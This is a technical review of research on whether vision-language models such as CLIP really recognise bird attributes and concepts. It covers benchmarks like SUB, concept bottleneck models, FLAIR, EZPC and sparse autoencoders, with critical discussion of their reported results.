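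Bader and colleagues generated 500 images for each combination of bird and attribute. InternVL, a model that answers questions about images, then picked the attribute from a list of options, and they kept the 50 images for which its confidence in the right answer was highest. If fewer than 50 passed, they dropped the combination. Four volunteers checked 40 images per attribute, and the team removed any attribute that was clearly right in fewer than 90% of those images. This left 33 species, 32 attributes and 768 combinations.

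In the test, CLIP and similar models compared each image with texts for all the options in a group, such as every crown colour, plus "none". The second column of figures is 100% minus the reported rate of correctly rejecting the old attribute.

| Model | Chose the attribute shown (%) | Chose the usual attribute, now absent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 39.2 | 26.9 |
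| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 45.5 | 26.8 |
| SigLIP 400m | 45.7 | 18.3 |
| SigLIP2 B/16 | 40.0 | 23.4 |
| EVA-CLIP | 46.8 | 22.4 |
| People | 92.4 | 2.7 |

The models chose the right attribute four to five times as often as chance, so they recognise attributes to some extent. But they were wrong more than half the time on images that people found easy. SigLIP2, a model from 2025, was no better than the older ones.

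Bader and colleagues conclude that these models infer attributes from the class they recognise. That fits the second column, but a model that detects blue without locating it could also choose "blue crown" for a blue jay with a yellow crown, because the bird still has blue feathers elsewhere. About a third of CLIP's answers were neither the attribute shown nor the usual one, and knowledge of the species doesn't easily explain those.

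The case that models infer attributes from the species is stronger for concept bottleneck models. These models usually learn from CUB labels that Koh and colleagues made by majority vote, so every photograph of a species has the same attributes. A model can get all of these right by recognising the species and recalling its attributes. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the labels agree with what annotators marked in individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Two of the models that Bader and colleagues tested matched the labels about 96% of the time, which is hard to do using only what each photograph shows.

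On SUB, the better of these two reported the new attribute in 40.8% of cases and the missing one in 48.4%. Bader and colleagues emphasise that all ten concept bottleneck models detected the new attribute less often than the 50% expected from guessing yes or no. This comparison understates the accuracy of models that seldom answer yes, such as one that detected only 0.39% of the new attributes but never reported a missing one. Averaging accuracy on new and missing attributes corrects for this, and nine of the ten models then score between 44% and 54%, about the same as guessing.

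The concept embedding model, which represents each concept by vectors instead of a single number, is the exception at 66%. Even this result is doubtful evidence of grounding, because Saralajew and colleagues found that this type of model barely changes its score for a concept when they cover the relevant part of the bird.

The images have limits. The volunteers recognised the intended species more than half the time for only 27 of the 33 birds. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes that SUB doesn't show the same bird before and after a single change, so one can't measure how changing only the crown affects a model's score. The concept bottleneck models were trained on photographs, so some of their errors could come from the images' synthetic style.

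*What You See Is What You Certify* (Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result that style can't explain, because training and testing both used FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds assembled from interchangeable parts. A concept bottleneck model identified each type of part with 94% to 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of bird. On new combinations of the same parts, its accuracy fell to 72% for beaks and 26% for tails. Separate networks that each saw only a crop of one part stayed at 98% or above, so the parts were still easy to recognise. The concept bottleneck model had learned to infer them from the rest of the bird.

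### FLAIR: matching text to parts of an image

Looking at parts separately also helps with matching images to text. CLIP's single image embedding has to serve for the crown, the wings and the branch alike. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *FLAIR*, with Akata among the authors, trained a model that computes a different image embedding for each text. It keeps an embedding for every patch of the image and uses the text embedding $t$ to decide how much each patch counts:

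$$v_t = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{tW_q\,(VW_k)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V W_v$$

The rows of $V$ are the patch embeddings, $d$ is their length, and $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ are matrices that the model learns. The softmax turns the match between text and patches into positive weights that sum to one. For a sentence about a dog's paw, most of the weight can thus go to the patches that show the paw.

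Xiao and colleagues trained FLAIR on 30 million images with long, model-written captions, which they split into pieces of one to three sentences. If the model summarised an image for one caption and compared the result with another caption, it could detect the mismatch from the two texts and ignore the image. To prevent this, FLAIR uses the same caption for both steps, even when that caption belongs to a different image.

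Xiao and colleagues measured the gain by splitting detailed human-written descriptions into single sentences and having each model find the image each sentence described. On one collection, FLAIR ranked the right image first for 25.0% of sentences, compared with 20.6% for a SigLIP model trained on 10 billion samples. When both were trained on the same 3 million images, FLAIR reached 15.1% and CLIP 10.3%. FLAIR was also about twice as good as OpenAI's CLIP at marking which parts of an image belong to a named class. It averaged 56.8% accuracy in ordinary classification, compared with 51.4% for a CLIP model trained on the same images, but this was well below the 74.4% of a CLIP model trained on 2 billion.

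Finding an image from a sentence doesn't test attribute recognition separately, since the objects the sentence names may be enough to identify the image even if the model ignores their colours. SUB would test attribute recognition more directly, but Bader and colleagues did not test FLAIR on it.

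## Concept layers and sparse features as explanations of CLIP

In 2025 and 2026, Akata and her co-authors published three studies of concept layers, like those in concept bottleneck models, for CLIP and similar models. Two of the studies use concepts that are named from the start, while in the third a network finds features by itself and people name them afterwards.

### Concept layers that work with any words

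In many recent concept bottleneck models, one can replace the concepts with nonsense and lose very little accuracy. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace this to the models' algebra. Their main example is the label-free CBM, a design from 2023. A vision network turns the image $x$ into a list of features $f(x)$. A matrix $W_c$ turns these features into concept scores, and it learns to match the similarity scores that CLIP gives for the same concepts. Another matrix, $W_f$, turns the concept scores into class scores. But two matrices in a row multiply into one:

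$$W_f\,\big(W_c\,f(x)\big) = (W_f W_c)\,f(x) = W f(x)$$

Suppose an image has the features (3, 1), and the best classifier would use only the 3. Let one concept score be the sum of the features, which is 4, and the other their difference, which is 2. The classifier can recover the 3 by adding half of each score, whether the concepts are named "red crest" and "short beak" or "emperors" and "mancipatio". In general, a concept layer loses no information if it has at least as many independent scores as features. ResNet-50, the vision network in this experiment, has 2,048 features, and Tapli and colleagues used 2,500 random strings.

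The linear model scored over 85% on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, both with strings such as "hboxpfschan" and with terms from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. This works because the classifier learns a separate weight for every string and class, and uses the weights to recover the original features. WaffleCLIP's random words instead work because all classes share them and their effects average out.

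As a remedy, Tapli and colleagues insert a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, between two linear layers that compute the concept scores. The model then no longer reduces to a single matrix, and replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowers accuracy by roughly 25 points on ImageNet100. They recommend that researchers always compare relevant and irrelevant concepts in this way.

Random strings still reach about 60%, however, while guessing would give 1%. The class scores are now

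$$W_f\,W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_1 f(x)\big)$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the two layers that compute the concept scores. $W_f$ and $W_2$ still merge into one matrix, so the classifier is a linear classifier on the hidden features $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 f(x))$. The concepts matter because they determine what these hidden features learn during training. Features that learn to predict the scores of random strings probably keep less information about the classes, but they clearly keep a lot.

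The ReLU also lowers accuracy when the concepts are relevant, from 87.96% for the linear version to 82.27%. Tapli and colleagues raise this to 85.47% through distillation, in which the final layer learns to imitate another classifier as well as to predict the correct labels. That classifier is linear, scores 91.30% and works directly on the image features rather than on concepts. Imitating it could therefore encourage leakage, where a concept's score carries information about the class that has nothing to do with the concept. Tapli and colleagues leave open whether their distilled models have this problem.

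They also propose a way to judge a set of concepts before training. For each image, a vision-language model scores all the concepts, and the method standardises the scores and keeps the highest 100. A softmax turns these into shares $p_j$, and the measure is their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{100} p_j \log p_j$$

Entropy is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum, 4.605, when all 100 score the same. With the vision-language model SAIL on ImageNet100, GPT-3's concepts had an entropy of 3.660 and random strings 4.565, equivalent to about 39 and 96 equally active concepts. The table adds the results for three other models and the accuracy of the finished classifier when each model scores GPT-3's concepts.

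| | SAIL | CLIP | FLAIR | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, GPT-3's concepts | 3.660 | 4.479 | 4.545 | 4.494 |
| Entropy, Roman law terms | 4.504 | 4.480 | 4.511 | 4.534 |
| Entropy, random strings | 4.565 | 4.555 | 4.565 | 4.522 |
| Accuracy with GPT-3's concepts (%) | 85.56 | 89.16 | 87.00 | 90.12 |

Tapli and colleagues describe the separation between relevant and irrelevant concepts as consistent across models, but only SAIL shows a large gap. With CLIP, Roman law terms score as well on the entropy measure as GPT-3's concepts do for photographs of animals and objects. On birds, they score slightly better than human-annotated attributes. SAIL also gives the least accurate classifier of the four, so anyone choosing a model by accuracy would pick one for which the entropy measure hardly works.

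### Whether the concepts are accurate and help people

A random-word control shows whether accuracy depends on the choice of concepts. Checking whether each concept score is right requires images with known concepts. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) used three such datasets in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* and gave every model the same list of annotated concepts. The table shows results for computer-generated shapes, where the task is to detect a red pill, and for CUB's 200 bird species. It reports F1 for class predictions, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. For concept predictions, it reports AUC, which is 1 if a concept always scores higher on images that show it than on images that don't.

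| Source of the concept labels | Shapes: class F1 | Shapes: concept AUC | Birds: class F1 | Birds: concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| CLIP (label-free CBM) | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The label-free CBM, Tapli and colleagues' main example, predicted classes almost as well as the model that learned from human labels, but its concepts were far less accurate. The absolute AUC values are puzzling, because random scores should give 0.5, so the differences between models are more informative. On birds, concepts were much better when the labels came from Grounding DINO, which finds objects in images from a text description. The problem therefore lies at least partly in CLIP's labels, and better labels could reduce it.

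Debole and colleagues also measured leakage. They trained a simple classifier on the concepts least related to the class and checked whether it did better with the model's concept scores than with the true concepts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the label-free CBM's leakage was 0.64 on shapes and 0.01 on birds. A model that learned from human labels also leaked, scoring 0.41 on a task with celebrity faces.

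Concepts can also be accurate without helping the person who reads them. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* with 705 people, who either classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent or told two species of sparrow apart. Some had no help, some saw the model's answer, some also saw its six concepts, and some could change the concepts and see how the answer changed. The model was right on 80% of the items.

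| Help from the model | Emails: people's accuracy (%) | Sparrows: people's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Answer only | 81 | 79 |
| Answer and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Answer and concepts they could change | 83 | 83 |

Showing the concepts gave no significant overall advantage over showing only the answer. It did help with emails the model got wrong, where people were right 68% of the time with the concepts and 55% with only the answer. For sparrows, about a third of those who could change concepts never did so. The rest reached 86%, significantly more than people who saw only the answer, though those who used the feature may have been more motivated.

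These conditions favored concept explanations. The models learned from annotated data, and Bogani and colleagues checked the labels by hand and chose sparrow pictures in which all the relevant features were visible. Concepts from CLIP would probably help less.

### EZPC: a CLIP score as a sum of concepts

Tapli and colleagues train a new classifier for a fixed list of classes. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, instead want to explain CLIP's own zero-shot predictions, including those for classes that were not part of the training. Akata is again a co-author. Their method, EZPC, learns a matrix $A$ with one column $A_j$ for each concept. Multiplying the image embedding $v$ and the text embedding $t_k$ of class $k$ by $A$ gives each of them a list of concept activations. The class score is the sum of the products:

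$$\text{score}(k) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} (v\cdot A_j)(t_k\cdot A_j)$$

A concept contributes a lot if both the image and the class name activate it strongly. For ImageNet, EZPC uses 4,751 concepts from GPT-3. $A$ starts out as the matrix $\Phi$ of the concepts' CLIP text embeddings, and training then minimises two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{dm}\lVert A-\Phi\rVert^2}_{\text{matching}} + \lambda\,\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{EZPC's class probabilities}\,\Vert\,\text{CLIP's}\big)}_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

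$d$ is the length of an embedding. The matching loss keeps each column close to the text embedding of its concept. The reconstruction loss measures how much EZPC's class probabilities differ from CLIP's, averaged over images. CLIP stays unchanged.

Ozdemir and colleagues trained $A$ on 80% of the classes and tested it on all of them. They report the harmonic mean of the accuracies on seen and unseen classes, which is low if either accuracy is low. On ImageNet-100, EZPC scored 0.682 and CLIP scored 0.693. On the full ImageNet, EZPC scored 0.481 and CLIP scored 0.530. EZPC chose the same class as CLIP for 92.9% of images on ImageNet-100 but only 72.4% on ImageNet, so for more than a quarter of ImageNet images, its explanation is for a different answer from CLIP's.

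Ozdemir and colleagues call the explanations "faithful to the model's decision process by construction", much as Menon and Vondrick called DCLIP "explainable by construction". The sum is indeed exact for EZPC's own score. But the score can also be written as

$$\text{score}(k) = v\,A A^{\top} t_k^{\top}$$

with $v$ and $t_k$ as rows. It depends on $A$ only through $AA^{\top}$, and many different matrices give the same product. If $Q$ is any rotation of the concept space, then $(AQ)(AQ)^{\top} = AA^{\top}$, although each column of $AQ$ is a mixture of many concepts. An even simpler change is to shuffle the columns, so that "a red crest on the head" labels the direction that used to belong to "a watch face". All class scores and predictions stay the same. Accuracy and agreement with CLIP therefore can't show that the names are right, and only the matching loss connects the columns to their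 names.

With the reconstruction loss alone, EZPC reached a harmonic mean of 0.693, the same as CLIP, while the matching loss alone gave 0. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 100 increased the harmonic mean from 0.682 to 0.692, but unrelated concepts then appeared among the top ones. Ozdemir and colleagues chose $\lambda = 1$ for most datasets to keep the explanations readable.

Even then, the names match the columns only loosely. The average cosine between a learned column and the text embedding of its own concept is 0.651, which Ozdemir and colleagues interpret as preserving the meaning. But the average cosine between the text embeddings of different concepts is 0.692, because CLIP's text embeddings point in broadly similar directions. It would be more informative to check whether each column is closer to its own concept than to the others.

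Some of the explanations make sense, such as "a red crest on the head" and "a red head" for cardinals. But the top concepts for cardinals also include "a pack of dholes", which are reddish wild dogs from Asia. "Chili peppers" appears for the American goldfinch and "Italian dish" for an amphitheatre. For a picture of the sea, EZPC lists a hammock that isn't in the picture. Ozdemir and colleagues attribute such cases to noise in CLIP's embeddings and limits of the concept list, among other causes, and note that some concepts reflect associations with the class. The formula allows this because it multiplies the image's activation by the class name's.

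Two further tests check whether the concepts are real. One used pictures of the indigo bunting, a blue bird, and mapped where a concept was most active. The peak fell on the bird in 96.7% of images for "a blue-gray body" and in 1.7% for "a red face". The two columns therefore behave differently, but the test covers only one species and two concepts that the researchers picked by hand. A column that responded to birds in general would also peak on the bird, so a comparison with "a yellow body" would be a better test of whether the column responds to colour.

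The other test removed the ten concepts that contributed most to a prediction. This changed the predicted class for 16.9% of images, compared with 1.4% for removing ten random concepts. But removing the ten largest terms in a sum will almost always change the result more than removing ten random ones, and that would be just as true if every concept had the wrong name.

Neither the paper nor its supplement includes a run with random words in place of the concepts. In the closest experiment, which varied the number of real concepts, the harmonic mean rose from 0.558 with 250 randomly chosen concepts to 0.672 with 1,000, then levelled off. That would be expected if $A$ mainly needs enough columns to reproduce CLIP's embedding space, and random strings might also provide those columns.

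### Features without preset names

A sparse autoencoder avoids the problem of wrong names at the start by not using any. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, with Akata as a co-author, trained such networks on CLIP's internal vectors for ImageNet photographs. The autoencoder turns a vector $v$ into a longer list of feature activations $\phi(v)$ and then tries to rebuild $v$ from them:

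$$\phi(v) = \sigma\big(W_{enc}^{\top}(v-b)\big), \qquad \hat{v} = W_{dec}^{\top}\,\phi(v) + b$$

Training adjusts the matrices and the vector $b$ to make $\hat{v}$ close to $v$. The function $\sigma$ keeps only the strongest activations, about 20 per image, and sets the rest to zero. Since few features can be active at once, each tends to specialise. People interpret a feature by looking at the images that activate it most.

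Pach and colleagues call a feature monosemantic if it responds to one kind of thing. Their score for a feature is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the feature:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n\neq m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m} a_n a_m}$$

Here $a_n$ is the feature's activation for image $n$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of the two images' embeddings from DINOv2, the model trained without text. A feature that is active only for koalas gets a high score, while one active for both telephones and rulers gets a low one.

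Pach and colleagues emphasise the best feature in each autoencoder, which scores between 0.57 and 1.00, compared with 0.01 for CLIP's own neurons. The averages are much lower, at 0.12 to 0.23 for CLIP's final embedding. A score of 1.00 requires the images that activate a feature to be practically identical in DINOv2's embedding, so the feature may respond to near-duplicate photographs instead of a useful concept. Part of the advantage over CLIP's neurons probably comes directly from sparsity. An ordinary neuron activates at least slightly for almost every image, so its score will be close to the average similarity of all images, whatever its top images show.

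The user study avoids this last problem by showing people only the top images. For each of 1,000 pairs of features, three people saw the 16 images that most activated each feature and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority agreed with the score in 79% of cases. Agreement was 56% when the two scores were almost equal and rose above 90% when they were far apart. So the score tracks what people see as one kind of thing. The study doesn't test whether the name someone gives a feature is right or whether CLIP needs that feature for its decisions.

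Pach and colleagues also tested how changing a feature affects the output of LLaVA, a system that answers questions about images by passing the output of CLIP's image network to a language model. They inserted an autoencoder between the two, set one feature to a chosen value for every part of the image, and passed the rebuilt vectors to the language model. When they gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a love poem, raising a feature for pencils made it write a poem about pencils. Lowering features for knives and laptops made LLaVA leave these objects out of its descriptions, though it still mentioned the strawberries and the pencil holder next to them.

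They also measured the effect over many features by having LLaVA describe the image in one word and using CLIP to compare that word with the images that most activate the changed feature. For 1,000 features and a white image, the change raised average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259, about two thirds of the way to 0.283, the average for correct pairs of images and class names.

This is better evidence than a high score next to a phrase, because someone who knows a feature's top images can predict what will happen when it changes. It also comes closer to what Akata asks of explanations that help repair a model. Setting a feature to a high value everywhere shows what it can do, but an ordinary image may never activate it that way. To explain why CLIP called a bird a cardinal, one would have to remove a feature that is active in that photograph and check whether the answer changes. The autoencoders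 for CLIP's final embedding also capture only 67% to 79% of its variance at this level of sparsity, and CLIP may be using some of what they miss.

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, object to adding autoencoders to an already trained model. They note that this can lower accuracy, as when another group's autoencoder reduced a CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 68.8% to 67.5%. They also cite earlier work in which most features responded only to images or only to text. This matters for explanation because CLIP's text network can't be used to name a feature that never responds to text.

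Qin and colleagues instead train CLIP to be sparse from the beginning. They make its final embedding 72 times longer and add a ReLU, but otherwise keep CLIP's usual training on image-text pairs. On average, only 0.66% of the resulting 55,296 features are active. The sparse model's ImageNet accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary CLIP model with similar training. Its average over six such benchmarks was slightly higher, at 75.6% compared with 75.1%, but it was worse at matching images with captions. Most features respond to both images and text, so Qin and colleagues can name a feature by finding which of 98,619 words activate it most. The images that most activate the feature usually fit those words.

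Their models scored 0.55 to 0.56 on ImageNet on a measure similar to the monosemanticity score, compared with 0.52 for two published autoencoders. They did not test the autoencoders by Pach and colleagues. They acknowledge that what they learn from a sparse model doesn't directly transfer to existing CLIP models, so their features can't explain the decisions of the CLIP models already in use.
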